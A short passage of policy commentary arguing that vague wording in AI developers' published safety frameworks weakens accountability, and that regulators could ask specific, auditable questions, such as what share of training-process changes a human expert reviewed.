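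Vagueness is a more serious problem than silence. A developer that has to publish a framework can fill it with words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", which are hard to prove false. A good-faith exemption reassures honest developers who make mistakes, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to be precise. Regulators could reduce the problem by asking specific questions like those that Charnock and colleagues propose. For example, if a company reports that a human expert reviewed 90% of the changes to its training process, an auditor with access to the records can check that figure.
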